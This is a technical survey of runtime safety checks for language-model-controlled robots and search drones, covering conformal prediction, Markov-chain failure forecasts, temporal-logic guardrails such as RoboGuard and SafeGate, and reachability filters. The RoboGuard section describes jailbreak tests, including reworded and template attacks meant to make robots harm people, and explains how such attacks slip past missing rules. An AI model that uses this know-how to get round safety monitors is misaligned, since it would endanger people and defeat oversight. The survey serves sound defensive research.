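Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues have a strong reason for updating the map. If the glove belongs to the missing person, it may be the best evidence available. A check that left it out would hold back a good lead because it lay far from where searchers expected. In the group's tests, the gate approved more plans after the update. They call the risk confirmation bias, in which an early belief makes later evidence seem to support it.

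The updated check still provides some independent test of a plan. The group found that most plans that failed even after an update involved clues in places the person was unlikely to have reached in the time available. A plan based on a stranger's glove on the far side of a river should therefore still have trouble passing. The glove is more dangerous if it lies on a busy trail near the last known point, because the missing person could plausibly have reached that spot.

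The overlap would be far greater if a language model drew the whole map, as in Zhang and colleagues' system. In a simulated search for five hikers, the main version of that system found all five in each of five runs, while six methods without a language model never found all five. But 26.3% of the model's responses prioritized cells that nobody could enter, even though its instructions prohibited this. Conventional software filtered out those cells before sending the drones.

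The researchers also gave the same information to five language models and compared their maps before any drone had searched. The top ten cells in DeepSeek V4 Flash's map included the locations of all three groups of hikers. DeepSeek V4 Pro's top ten included one, and Qwen3 Max's included none. If such a map were used to check a plan, the result would depend heavily on which model had produced the map. All the runs used one landscape and one party of hikers, so they can't show how often these models would disagree in other searches.

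One way to fix the Notre Dame gate would be to check each plan against both the updated map and the map from before the clue. A plan that passes only on the updated map depends on the clue, so the system could send it to an operator with the image attached. In the glove example, the operator might notice that the missing person wasn't wearing gloves. This would take little extra computation because the software already has both maps, but an operator would have to review every surprising clue, including the genuine ones.

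CAIRN may have avoided part of this problem through the order of its steps. In its listed stages, the language model applies the entropy rule first, an operator can then reject the clue, and the system updates its beliefs last. In this order, the clue can't influence the beliefs that decide whether the plan it prompts needs permission. In the account of the simulated search, however, the red hat raises belief in the waterways search before the alert.

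Another repair would let the size of the update reflect how often the pipeline's grades are right. Let *w* be the chance that a clue with a given grade really belongs to the missing person. If a stranger's object leaves the map as it was, the new probability for an area is

$$p_{\text{new}} = w\,p_{\text{genuine}} + (1-w)\,p_{\text{old}}$$

Here *p*genuine is the probability the area would have if the clue were certainly genuine. If *p*genuine is 60%, the old probability is 3%, and *w* is one half, the area's new probability is about 32%.

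*w* is hard to estimate. The group's tests included only ten irrelevant clues, and a pipeline that wrongly accepted 5% of such clues would still reject all ten about 60% of the time. On a popular trail, there might be 20 lost gloves, bottles and hats for every object that belongs to the missing person. With a 5% error rate, the pipeline would accept on average one stranger's object for each genuine clue it found, so *w* would be only about one half. In a remote valley with almost no other visitors, *w* would be much higher for the same pipeline.

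## Calibrated uncertainty and forecasts of failure

To estimate *w*, engineers would have to compare the pipeline's past grades with what later proved true. Such records can also support checks that need no map. *Conformal prediction* uses past tasks to calculate how confident a model must be in a choice before a robot acts on it. A *Markov chain* learned from past runs forecasts how likely the current run is to end in harm.

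### Conformal prediction step by step

When a language model answers a multiple-choice question, it gives each option a probability. These probabilities can be very inaccurate. Options rated 90% likely might be right only 70% of the time. Conformal prediction leaves the probabilities unchanged and measures how low the model has rated the right option in past tasks. In a new task, it keeps every option rated at least that high.

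Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, applied the method to robots that plan with a language model. Their system, KnowNo, works as follows:

1. The model receives an instruction and a description of the scene, and writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D. The software adds option E, "an option not listed here".
2. The model chooses a letter, and the software reads off the probability of each one. Letters work better than whole sentences because a sentence's probability depends heavily on its length.
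3. Before the robot goes into use, people label the right option in *N* calibration tasks. Each task gets a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right option.
4. The designer picks an acceptable error rate *ε*. The software sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the one in position (*N* + 1)(1 − *ε*), rounded up. This score is the threshold, *q̂*.
5. In a new task, the software keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − *q̂*. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose, and if E is right, the person supplies the missing step.

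With 99 calibration tasks and an error rate of 10%, the position is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so *q̂* is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.75, an option needs a probability of at least 0.25 to stay.

Suppose the search drone finds the broken glasses, and its model gives Trail-10 a probability of 0.55, Trail-11 0.30, Lake-5 0.10 and "somewhere else" 0.05. Both trails stay because they exceed the 0.25 cutoff, so the drone asks. If Trail-10 had received 0.80, no other option could have reached the cutoff, and the drone would have gone there without asking.

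This works if the new task is *exchangeable* with the 99 calibration tasks, meaning that it could just as well have been one of them. Its score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th smallest calibration score. In that case, the right option stays in the set. This holds however good or bad the model is.

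Stricter error targets need more data. An error rate of 1% requires at least 99 tasks, and with exactly 99, the threshold is the highest score among them. An error rate of 0.1% requires at least 999 tasks.

Tasks with several steps need a further change because errors accumulate. If each of five steps kept the right option 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five would keep it in only 59% of tasks. Ren and colleagues therefore score a whole sequence by the lowest probability the model gave to any of its right steps. The resulting threshold is calibrated for the full task.

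### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee is an average over tasks like the calibration tasks and may not hold for a particular decision. If four-fifths of searches are easy and the set always contains the right area, while the rest are hard and the set contains it only half the time, the average is still 90%. An operator on a hard search would be wrong to rely on that figure.

The average also depends on which tasks happen to be drawn for calibration. With 99 tasks and a 10% error rate, about one calibration set in a hundred would give a true coverage below 82%. Ren and colleagues allow for this by using 400 tasks and a slightly stricter error rate, so the promised coverage holds for 99% of the calibration sets they might have drawn.

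Confident mistakes are harder to deal with. Suppose the model gives a wrong area a probability of 0.97 in 5% of searches. Those mistakes fit within the 10% allowance, so the drone acts on them without asking. If such mistakes made up more than 10% of the calibration tasks, the threshold would drop far enough to include low-probability options, and the drone would ask much more often.

Conformal prediction adds no new evidence about the search in progress. A high-confidence proposal to search the far side of a river with no bridge would pass, even though the lost-person model would assign that area a very low probability. In this respect, conformal prediction resembles self-critique more than the probability map does, but its threshold is based on real outcomes rather than the proposing model's evaluation of its own output.

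A list that lacks the right option is also a problem. Option E helps only if the model gives it enough probability, and a model that failed to list the right area may also underestimate the chance that its list is incomplete.

KnowNo's guarantee of completed tasks assumes that the person who answers picks the right option whenever the set contains it. That is reasonable in a kitchen, where whoever said "place the bowl in the microwave" knows which bowl they meant. For a search team, this assumption is the biggest difficulty, because the operator doesn't know where the missing man is. Even if the set contains the right area 90% of the time, the operator may choose another one.

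Labelling has the same problem. Nobody knows the right area to search until searchers find the person, and one search can produce many clues that are not independent. A team could ask search experts to label written scenarios, but the guarantee would then only cover agreement with the experts.

### Tests of KnowNo

Ren and colleagues compared KnowNo with a simpler rule, Simple Set, which adds options in order of probability until their combined probability passes a fixed level. They tuned Simple Set so that both methods planned equally well in simulation, then ran them on real robots. One robot sorted toy food by a person's partly stated preferences, with a target success rate of 75%. The other was given ambiguous or potentially unsafe instructions in an office kitchen, with a target of 85%.

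| Robot and method | Right plan | Task completed | Tasks with a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| Sorting food, Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| Sorting food, no help | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen, Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen, no help | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo's plans met both targets with fewer questions than Simple Set. Much of the success came from human help, though. The food-sorting robot needed help in 92% of its tasks, which is a heavy load on the people who have to answer.

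In the kitchen, the robot had the right plan 87% of the time but completed only 76% of tasks, below the target of 85%. The guarantee assumes that the robot can carry out the chosen step and that the text describes the scene correctly. On a drone, strong wind can break the first assumption, and a detector that misses a stream can break the second.

The researchers also tested GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, without running it on the robot. It favoured the letters D and E regardless of what they stood for. Calibration made the model ask for help more often instead of making more errors. Its plans were still right 87% of the time, but it needed help in 86% of tasks, compared with 67% for the original model.

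### Later versions for other robots

*SafePath* (2025) applies the same idea to driving. One language model proposes several paths from a written description of the scene, and another narrows them down by answering a multiple-choice question. Conformal prediction then produces a set that contains at least one safe path with a chosen probability. Other paths in the set may be unsafe, so the software picks the one with the lowest expected collision risk, or hands over to a person when uncertainty is high.

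KnowNo asks a question whenever it is uncertain, but asking doesn't help if the robot can't do the task. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) distinguishes unclear instructions from tasks the robot can't do, using a robot arm. The arm's controller proposes ten movements, a learned simulator predicts the result of each, and a Gemini model describes the results in words. Another Gemini model, the verifier, assigns probabilities to these descriptions and to "none of the above". If one movement remains after calibration, the arm performs it. If several options remain, it asks what the user meant. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to guide the arm and learns from the correction.

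The verifier was calibrated on 80 pairs of scenes and instructions, half of them ambiguous, with a target of 85%. In the task of placing a cup in one of two bins, an earlier uncalibrated verifier had improved success by 45% on clear instructions but only 15% on ambiguous ones. Letting the arm ask questions added 15% on the ambiguous ones, and training on people's corrections added 15% more. With 20 trials per condition, a gain of 15% is at most about three more successes.

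Yuan and colleagues also found that the verifier's raw probabilities were too confident. Given the instruction "put the block in my dominant-hand side hole" and a set of movements that all used the right-hand hole, it strongly favoured that hole and did not account for the chance that the user was left-handed. They improved the probabilities by having the model list the instruction's possible meanings and estimate how likely each was before rating the movements. Step-by-step reasoning without this structure led the model to treat almost everything as ambiguous, so the arm asked questions in nearly every case.

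A robot can respond to a low score by turning back instead of asking. In *CPNav* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a robot drives around an unfamiliar flat looking for an object such as a bed, while GPT-5 Nano, a small vision-language model, scores the directions it could take. The robot ignores directions that score below a calibrated threshold. If none pass, it returns to an earlier point and tries another branch.

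Chen and colleagues set the threshold by running 500 simulated searches. In each one, the software looked for a successful route whose lowest step score was as high as possible, and used that score for calibration. The threshold was only 0.06, and about a quarter of the calibration routes contained a step that scored even lower. This reflects their chosen error rate, which allowed the method to discard a good route in up to 30% of searches.

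Calibration raised the success rate from 81.0% to 86.0% on one set of 200 simulated searches, and from 68.5% to 77.0% on another. In two real flats, the robot found its target in 20 of 24 searches with calibration and 16 of 24 without. Calibration also cut the average distance driven on the first simulated set from 35.4 metres to 29.2. A different navigation method, STRIVE, needed only 17.6 metres and succeeded 82.5% of the time, so it might suit a drone with a small battery better.

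The formal guarantee is weaker than these results, at only 55% for the real flats. It also assumes that the robot has enough steps to go back and try every remaining branch, which a drone with 20 minutes of battery could not do across a valley.

Work on aircraft uses some of the same methods. *No Training, Better Flights* (2026) shows that a vision-language model guiding a drone can propose several separate clusters of waypoints from the same starting position. The system generates many proposals, scores them and picks the best, which makes the choice less random but doesn't calibrate it against past outcomes. *Uncertainty-Aware Vision-Based Autonomous Aerial Refueling* (2026) uses conformal prediction to bound the error in an aircraft's estimate of where the tanker's refuelling basket is. The bound doesn't cover the decision to fly to the basket, which can be wrong even when the position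 estimate is exactly right.

### Forecasting failure with a Markov chain

A choice can look reasonable and still lead to harm later. *ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025) gives the example of a household robot that turns on the stove and is then asked to fetch a parcel. The robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Leaving doesn't break this rule at once, so a monitor that only detects violations would react too late.

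ProbGuard, called Pro2Guard in *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (He and Yu, 2026), estimates the risk in advance. It uses a Markov chain, which models a process as moves between states, where the chance of each move depends only on the current state. An engineer first writes yes-or-no tests, such as whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether it has been away too long. Each combination of answers is a state, and the engineer marks which states are unsafe.

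The software then counts the moves between states in past runs. In Wang and Wei's example, 31 of 184 moves from "in the kitchen with the stove off" led to "stove on", which gives a probability of about 17%. The software uses these counts to calculate how likely the robot is to stay safe from each state onwards. It intervenes when that probability falls below a threshold, *θ*.

A chain with invented numbers shows the calculation. In state 0, the robot is in the kitchen with the stove on. It leaves with probability 0.2, which puts it in state 1, and otherwise turns the stove off and finishes safely. From state 1, it stays away too long with probability 0.3, which counts as harm, and otherwise returns to state 0. If *h*₀ and *h*₁ are the chances of eventual harm from the two states, then

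$$h_0 = 0.2\,h_1, \qquad h_1 = 0.3 + 0.7\,h_0$$

Substituting the first equation into the second gives *h*₁ = 0.3 / 0.86, or about 35%, so *h*₀ is about 7%. The risk in state 1 is higher than 30% because a robot that returns to the kitchen may leave again.

The chances of staying safe are therefore 93% in state 0 and 65% in state 1. With *θ* at 0.9, the monitor intervenes when the robot leaves the kitchen. At 0.5 it never intervenes, and at 0.95 it intervenes as soon as the stove is on, which would make cooking impossible.

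### The cost in lost tasks

Wang and Wei tested ProbGuard on simulated household tasks using an agent that ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. They learned each chain from 30 runs. The monitor either stopped the agent or added a warning to its prompt that named the rule at risk, the current state and the evidence for the forecast. The last column of the table, calculated from their results, divides the fall in completed tasks by the fall in unsafe runs.

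| Intervention | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks | Completed tasks lost per unsafe run prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% | – |
| Stop, *θ* = 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% | 1.29 |
| Stop, *θ* = 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% | 1.10 |
| Stop, *θ* = 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% | 0.95 |
| Stop, *θ* = 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% | 0.91 |
| Warn, *θ* = 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% | 0.44 |

The strictest setting removed almost all the unsafe runs, but also more than four-fifths of the completed tasks. A monitor that stopped runs at random would lose about 1.46 completed tasks for each unsafe run it prevented, because that was the initial ratio of completed tasks to unsafe runs. Stopping runs based on the forecast did only modestly better.

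Warnings worked much better. They cut unsafe runs by about two-thirds and kept 80% of the completed tasks, because the agent could turn off the stove and carry on. But 14% of runs still ended unsafely. The agent may ignore the warning, since it is only text. If the harm is serious, a designer could warn first and stop the robot if the risk stays high.

The other test used Apollo, self-driving software that contains no language model. With *θ* at 0.3, ProbGuard raised no false alarms on safe drives and warned of violations up to 15.84 seconds ahead, but in three of the seven dangerous scenarios the warning came less than a second ahead. At 0.5, the false-alarm rate was 75%. At 0.7, the longest warning grew to 38.66 seconds, but the monitor raised an alarm in every safe scenario. Wang and Wei attribute the false alarms mainly to the strict thresholds and partly to errors in the learned chain.

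Speed is less of a problem. Calculating the risk took about 430 milliseconds per decision in the household tests, but the software can calculate it in advance for every state and look up the answer. That took less than 50 milliseconds with 32 states, compared with the 12 seconds the Notre Dame pipeline needs for a clue.

### Data and guarantees

Conformal prediction needs examples of correct choices, so it can be calibrated without any accidents. Labelling KnowNo's 400 calibration tasks took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for longer ones.

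A Markov chain can be trained without labels for individual choices, but its training data must include runs that went wrong. Such runs are scarce in robot datasets, and collecting more can endanger people and robots, as Sinha and colleagues point out. In the stove example, 30 runs from state 0 would include about two harmful ones on average, with an 11% chance of none. If one run in a thousand were harmful, the chance of seeing none in 30 would be 97%.

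ProbGuard partly corrects for this by adding one imaginary move to the count for every transition the engineer considers possible. Suppose the 30 runs included seven visits to state 1, and all seven led back to the kitchen. The estimated chance of harm from that state would be one in nine, or 11%, which is better than zero but well below the true 30%.

The guarantees also differ: a conformal set contains the right option at a chosen rate, even when the model's probabilities are poor, while the guarantee available for ProbGuard concerns the accuracy of its forecast. Wang and Wei calculate that it would take between 530 and about 100,000 runs for the household chains to establish with 95% confidence that an estimated risk is within 10 percentage points of the true one. A weaker version of the guarantee for driving needs 185 to 1,016 runs. Their experiments used 30 runs per chain, so the results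 show that the monitor can be useful but do not guarantee that its probabilities are accurate.

More runs would not fix a badly chosen set of states. If the tests for a drone cover battery level but not wind, the chain assigns the same state to a drone with half its charge in calm air and in a gale. Its forecast would then overestimate the risk of failure in calm air and underestimate it in a gale.

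For the search drone, conformal prediction could help decide whether the model's choice of area is clear enough to act on. The chain could forecast failures that show up in flight logs, such as having too little charge left to get home. It would struggle to forecast a search of the wrong valley, because nothing in the log marks when that mistake begins.

### Unfamiliar conditions

Both checks assume that future conditions will resemble past ones. Kim and colleagues warn that checks on a robot's decisions, including those based on uncertainty, perform much worse when conditions change.

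Suppose a team calibrates its drone on summer searches and then flies it over snow. The model may now give the correct area a probability below the 0.25 threshold in 30% of tasks instead of 10%. Coverage then falls from 90% to 70%, but the software still reports a 90% guarantee. Somebody may notice if the model spreads its probability over more areas, because the drone will ask for help more often, but there is no such warning if the model stays confident.

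A threshold calibrated for one camera may not suit another. Chen and colleagues kept their threshold fixed and narrowed the simulated camera's field of view from 131 to 69 degrees, and the success rate dropped from 86.0% to 40.0%. Part of the drop must come from the robot seeing less, so the test can't isolate the effect of the outdated threshold. Before the trials in real flats, Chen and colleagues recalibrated with simulator settings that matched the real robot. Yuan and colleagues also recalibrate after the arm has learned from corrections, because its controller then proposes different movements.

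The Markov chain can flag a new situation only if that situation produces a new combination of answers to the engineer's tests. If the resulting state has no past visits and two possible next moves, one of them harmful, ProbGuard's formula gives each move a probability of one half, and the monitor would intervene under most reasonable thresholds. But if snow changes none of the test answers, the drone remains in a familiar state and gets the same forecast as it would without snow.

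*Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) combines the two approaches by adding conformal prediction to a learned forecast of an aircraft's behaviour. It also compares the current flight with its nearest neighbours in past data. A search drone could use a similar comparison to detect when its situation has no close precedent, and then send the decision to a person regardless of the forecast.

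## Rules in temporal logic and limits on reachable states

A written rule needs no calibration data. "Never enter the airport's airspace" applies over snow as it does in summer, provided the software can determine where the airspace is and where the drone is going. To enforce the rule automatically, engineers have to turn it into something a program can test.

### From a sentence to a test

Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, build rules from *atomic propositions*. These are statements that are either true or false at a given moment, such as "the robot is in the lab" or "there is a cup on the table". Temporal logic combines them with symbols for order and time. Many robot rules need only *G* for "always", *F* for "eventually" and ¬ for "not". Two rules for the search drone could be

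$$G\,\neg\,\text{airspace} \qquad \text{and} \qquad F\,\text{base}$$

The formula on the left means that the drone is never in the airport's airspace. The one on the right means that it reaches its base at some point.

A program can test a plan against both rules with a *finite automaton*, which is a fixed set of states and a table of moves between them. This one has three states: it starts in "waiting", moves to "done" when the drone reaches its base, and moves to "broken" if the drone enters the airspace. No move leads out of "broken". The program reads the plan one place at a time and passes it if the automaton finishes in "done".

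| Plan | State after each place | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trail-10, Lake-5, base | waiting, waiting, done | pass |
| Trail-10, airspace, base | waiting, broken, broken | fail |
| Trail-10, Lake-5 | waiting, waiting | fail |
| Trail-10, base, Lake-5 | waiting, done, done | pass |

The last plan passes even though it leaves the drone at the lake, because *F* base requires only a visit. The formula *FG* base, which means that from some point on the drone is always at its base, is closer to what a rescue team would want. With that formula, leaving the base would move the automaton from "done" back to "waiting". It is easy to choose the wrong formula because "the drone must return to base" seems to fit both.

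The list of places also has to include everywhere the drone passes through. A straight flight from Trail-10 to Lake-5 might cross the airspace, and a program that checked only the destinations would accept the flight.

The symbol *U* means "until", so ¬land *U* permission means that the drone doesn't land before it has permission. The arrow means "if … then", so *G*(clue ⇒ *F* report) means that a report eventually follows every clue.

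The same automaton can check a flight as it happens. It can detect a broken "never" rule at once, but it can't detect mid-flight that a drone has broken a rule to "eventually" return, because the drone may still do so. *Signal temporal logic* solves this with time limits, such as returning within 20 minutes. It also measures by how much a flight keeps or breaks a rule. If a drone must always stay at least 50 metres from a fence and its distances are 120, 45 and 80 metres, the result is −5, because at its closest it was 5 metres too near.

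An automaton can also help choose among proposals. In *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime* (2026), a learned controller proposes several short movements, and software ranks them by how far each is likely to advance the automaton towards an accepting state.

Someone still has to translate the rules into a form a program can check. *LabGuard* (2026) compiles laboratory rules written in ordinary language into a monitor. If a robot proposes a transfer that would mix hydrochloric acid with bleach, the monitor blocks it before the robot moves. A program can't apply a rule that doesn't name specific hazards, such as "avoid hazardous areas", until something identifies the hazardous areas in that particular place.

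### RoboGuard

Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, use a language model for that step. Their system, RoboGuard, checks plans from SPINE, the planner behind the Pennsylvania field trials, and works as follows:

1. Before the robot goes into use, a designer writes general rules and lists the functions the robot can carry out. The tests used three rules: respect privacy, don't physically harm anyone, and avoid potentially hazardous areas.
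2. While the robot operates, its mapping software keeps a world model of regions and objects. Links between them show where the robot can travel and which objects it can get to from each region.
3. A second language model, which the researchers call the "root of trust", applies each rule to the current world model. It reasons step by step and writes the results in temporal logic.
4. Conventional software joins these formulas into one safety specification, builds an automaton from it and runs the proposed plan through the automaton.
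5. If the plan ends in an accepting state, the robot may carry it out. Otherwise the software returns the safety specification in place of the plan.

For example, if the world model places a building site in region 4, the second model might write *G* ¬goto(region 4). A plan to visit region 2 and then region 4 would fail.

The second model, which writes the rules, never receives the user's instructions, so someone who tricks the planner with a cleverly worded request can't trick the second model the same way. Both models are GPT-4o in the tests, so they could make the same errors, but the planner doesn't decide whether its own plan passes.

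Ravichandran and colleagues describe the method as following the proposed plan as far as safety allows, but their published algorithm returns either the whole plan or only the specification. If a plan has nine harmless stops and one forbidden stop, the algorithm discards all ten. A specification made up only of "never" rules gives the robot no task, so the robot can satisfy it by standing still.

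### The tests of RoboGuard

The researchers wanted to test the worst case, so they tried RoboGuard mainly with *adversarial prompts*, requests worded to make a model do something it would normally refuse. They chose seven kinds of harmful behaviour, including blocking an emergency exit and colliding with a person, and wrote ten versions of each. They ran all 70 prompts in three kinds of simulated environment, for 210 trials per attack method. The table shows how often the robot would have carried out the harmful plan.

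| How the request reached the planner | Without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Asked directly | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Placed in a misleading template | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| Reworded by an automated attack | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| Reworded with full access to the guardrail's internal state | – | 5.2% |

Without RoboGuard, the planner refused almost every direct request, but its training gave little protection against the reworded ones. RoboGuard stopped most of those, and the robot still completed all the safe tasks, such as finding an object or inspecting a harmless area.

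Step-by-step reasoning made attacks much less likely to succeed. In the office-building environments, 4.3% of attacks succeeded against the full system, compared with 12.8% when the second model wrote its formulas without reasoning first. Raising the model's temperature from 0 to 0.5 did not change the success rate with reasoning, but increased it to 25.7% without reasoning. In earlier tests, reasoning had made some models worse at recognising impossible tasks. The task here was easier because the model only had to go through three rules one at a time, with a list of objects provided.

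The team then put the system on a Clearpath Jackal, a small wheeled robot that builds its own world model with a camera and laser scanner. They tested it with 35 harmful requests and ten safe ones. The automated attack succeeded every time without RoboGuard and never with it, and all ten safe tasks went ahead. Ravichandran and colleagues explain the perfect score by saying they could create harder situations in simulation than on the real robot. Ten safe tasks are also too few to show that false alarms are rare.

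These figures have limited predictive value for a search drone because they emphasise attacks. The drone's planner is more likely to misinterpret a harmless request than to receive a malicious one, and the resulting error may not resemble any of the seven harmful behaviours.

### What the guarantee depends on

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the output of the checking step always satisfies the safety specification, whatever plan the language model proposes. The proof takes the specification as given, so it can't establish that the second model wrote the right one. The successful attacks worked because a rule was missing or wrong. Some of the missed rules were about complicated timing, and others depended on a subtle meaning, such as recognising that a hammer can be a weapon.

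The second model can also write rules only about what the world model contains. In one trial on the real robot, an attacker told it to find a person and collide with them. The world model contained no people at first, so RoboGuard produced no rule about people and let the robot explore. Once the mapping software had detected a person, RoboGuard wrote a rule that kept the robot away. This worked because the software detected the person before the robot reached them. If a search drone's detector missed a group of walkers under trees, the automaton would accept a low pass over them despite a rule against flying low over people.

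These gaps add up. If the world model omits 5% of hazards and the language model writes no rule for 2% of the rest, about 7% of hazards have no rule, and even an automaton that makes no mistakes cannot guard against them.

A later system from some of the same researchers needs no map made in advance. In *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026) give a vision-language model the robot's camera images and ask it to describe safe and unsafe regions with the four words "on", "near", "around" and "between". If it notices a wet-floor sign, it should mark the region around the sign as unsafe. Other software finds the sign and the floor in the image and projects them onto a grid. Each grid cell's probability of being safe is the share of its observed points that the software classed as safe. A control barrier function then keeps the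 robot within cells whose probability is above a threshold.

This system, CORE, prevented unsafe plans nearly five times as often as methods that didn't reason about context. Its guarantee is only probabilistic, because the software may fail to detect a hazard. The guarantee also assumes that the robot recognises an unsafe region before entering it. A sign that is hard to make out in one frame is usually hard to make out in the next, so repeated looks help less than they would if each were independent. If a camera has an 80% chance of detecting a hazard, five independent looks would all miss it only 0.03% of the time, but in the extreme case, where the looks all succeed or fail together, five are no better than one. CORE allows for this by using a deliberately low estimate of how often detection succeeds.

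Some properties of a scene are also hard to turn into true-or-false statements. Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, replace those statements with a measure of similarity. A neural network converts the current camera image and a set of reference images into lists of numbers, and a condition counts as met if the distance between the lists is within a threshold set by conformal calibration. An engineer could then specify "never approach a scene like this one" without naming what makes it dangerous, although the rule would depend on how well the network measures similarity.

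### SafeGate and its contracts

RoboGuard checks a plan after the planner writes it. Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, argue that some commands should never reach the planner. They also object that checks based on written constraints catch only the problems an engineer anticipated. Their system, SafeGate, starts by looking for hazards.

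A language model first analyzes the command alone, then the command in its surroundings, and then the person the robot is serving. At each level it checks for physical, psychological and operational hazards, and for harm the result might cause later. For example, the robot may safely put a box down at the top of the stairs, and someone may trip over it an hour later. The model must also list missing information, such as the person's age, and must not assume that the missing details are harmless.

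SafeGate then matches each hazard to a template in a library written by people. Each template contains conditions that would prevent the hazard. A fixed set of rules, with no language model involved, makes the decision:

- SafeGate rejects the command if it carries a severe hazard that no condition could prevent.
- It defers to a person if a hazard has no template, if critical information is missing, or if the model is unsure about a severe hazard or how to prevent it.
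- Otherwise it authorises the command.

An authorised command comes with a *task safety contract*, which combines the conditions from the matching templates. *Invariants* must hold throughout the task, *guards* must hold before a particular action, and *abort conditions* stop the robot at once. A contract for carrying hot coffee might require the cup to stay upright throughout, the recipient to be awake before the handover, and the robot to stop if a child comes within half a metre.

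Before the robot moves, software steps through the plan and tracks where the robot and objects would be, which doors would be open and how close people would be. If the plan breaks the contract and several attempts to repair it fail, SafeGate rejects the command. During the task, a monitor checks guards and abort conditions before each action, and invariants and abort conditions after it. Any violation halts the robot, and the planner can't restart it.

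Obi and colleagues tested the authorisation stages on a benchmark of 230 written commands. They compared the stages with RoboGuard, two language models that each judged the command from a single prompt, and SELP, a planner that derives its constraints from the wording of the command.

| Method | Safe commands authorised | Unsafe commands authorised |
|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 92.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o, single prompt | 51.8% | 0.0% |
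| Gemini 2.5 Flash, single prompt | 12.0% | 0.0% |
| SELP | 85.5% | 26.0% |
| RoboGuard | 74.7% | 39.0% |

RoboGuard's 39% is far above the 2.3% in its designers' own tests, and RoboGuard also blocked a quarter of the safe commands. Much of the difference probably comes from the hazards in each test. General rules about privacy, harm and dangerous places suit a command to ram a pedestrian, but they help less with "bring the bottle from the fridge to the person in the bedroom", where the danger depends on what the bottle contains. RoboGuard can also only allow or block a command, even when the right response is to ask a question.

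SafeGate deferred only 28.3% of the ambiguous commands and gave a definite answer to the rest, while GPT-4o deferred 91.3%. The benchmark labels these as commands for which a robot should ask for more information, though Obi and colleagues present SafeGate's lower rate as selectiveness. They also created both the benchmark and the first version of the template library, which may favour SafeGate over methods designed around other hazards.

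In a further test with 30 hazardous household scenarios in simulation, SafeGate blocked all 30, while RoboGuard authorised 28. With no safe scenarios in the test, a gate that refused everything would also have scored perfectly. The researchers also ran the contracts and the runtime monitor on a real robot, but they report only that these worked well and give no figures.

The timing of checks would matter more for a drone than for a kitchen robot. Picking up a cup takes seconds, but "fly to Trail-10" might be a single action lasting three minutes. A monitor that tests its invariants only after each action would not detect a dangerous approach to a cliff until the flight was over, so a drone needs a check that covers the movement itself.

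### Every place the robot could end up

*Reachability analysis* calculates all the states a machine could be in after carrying out a command, and allows the command only if none of them is forbidden. A state usually includes position, heading and speed. The calculation has to cover a set of states because the machine can never measure its position or follow a command exactly.

Let *R*ₖ be the set of states the robot could be in at step *k*, *u*ₖ the command at that step, *f* the robot's response to a command, and *W* the set of possible disturbances, such as wheel slip or wind. The next set is

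$$R_{k+1} = \{\, f(x, u_k) + w \;:\; x \in R_k,\ w \in W \,\}$$

A plan passes if no *R*ₖ overlaps an obstacle.

For example, a robot might move in a straight line from a starting position known to within 0.1 metres, with each command moving it forward 0.5 metres, give or take 0.05. After three steps, it is most likely 1.5 metres ahead of its starting point, but the uncertainty has grown to 0.1 + 3 × 0.05 = 0.25 metres, so it could be anywhere from 1.25 to 1.75 metres ahead. If a wall stands at 1.7 metres, the filter blocks the plan, even though the robot would probably stop short. With steps of 0.45 metres, the range becomes 1.10 to 1.60 metres and the filter allows the plan.

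Hafez, Naderi Akhormeh and colleagues (2025), in *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis*, put such a filter between GPT-4o and two small robots, a simulated TurtleBot3 and a physical model car called a JetRacer. GPT-4o had unusually direct control. It received the TurtleBot3's position, laser readings and distance to the goal, and replied with a speed and turning rate for each of the next three steps. For the JetRacer, it planned five steps.

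The researchers recorded 600 steps of driving in an empty space, rather than writing equations for how the robots move, and used this record to calculate a set guaranteed to contain every state the robot could reach. The calculated set is larger than the true one, so the filter may block safe plans. If the set touches an obstacle, the software adjusts the speeds and turning rates to move the set clear. If it can't do that within one time step, the robot reverts to its previous safe plan, which ends with the robot stopped.

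The robot had no collisions in any of the set-ups Hafez and colleagues report, although they don't say how many runs each had. It could pass within 0.1 metres of an obstacle, compared with 0.5 metres for a filter that checked only one step ahead. The calculation took 0.04 seconds with three obstacles and three planned steps, and 0.22 seconds with five obstacles and ten steps. GPT-4o was slower, because its usage limits allowed at most 1.5 plans a second.

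Safety here means only that the robot doesn't hit anything; it may still fail to reach its destination. The language model sometimes failed to produce a workable plan when the wording of the prompt changed, and the researchers had to specify a minimum speed in the prompt because the model otherwise tended to set the speed to zero.

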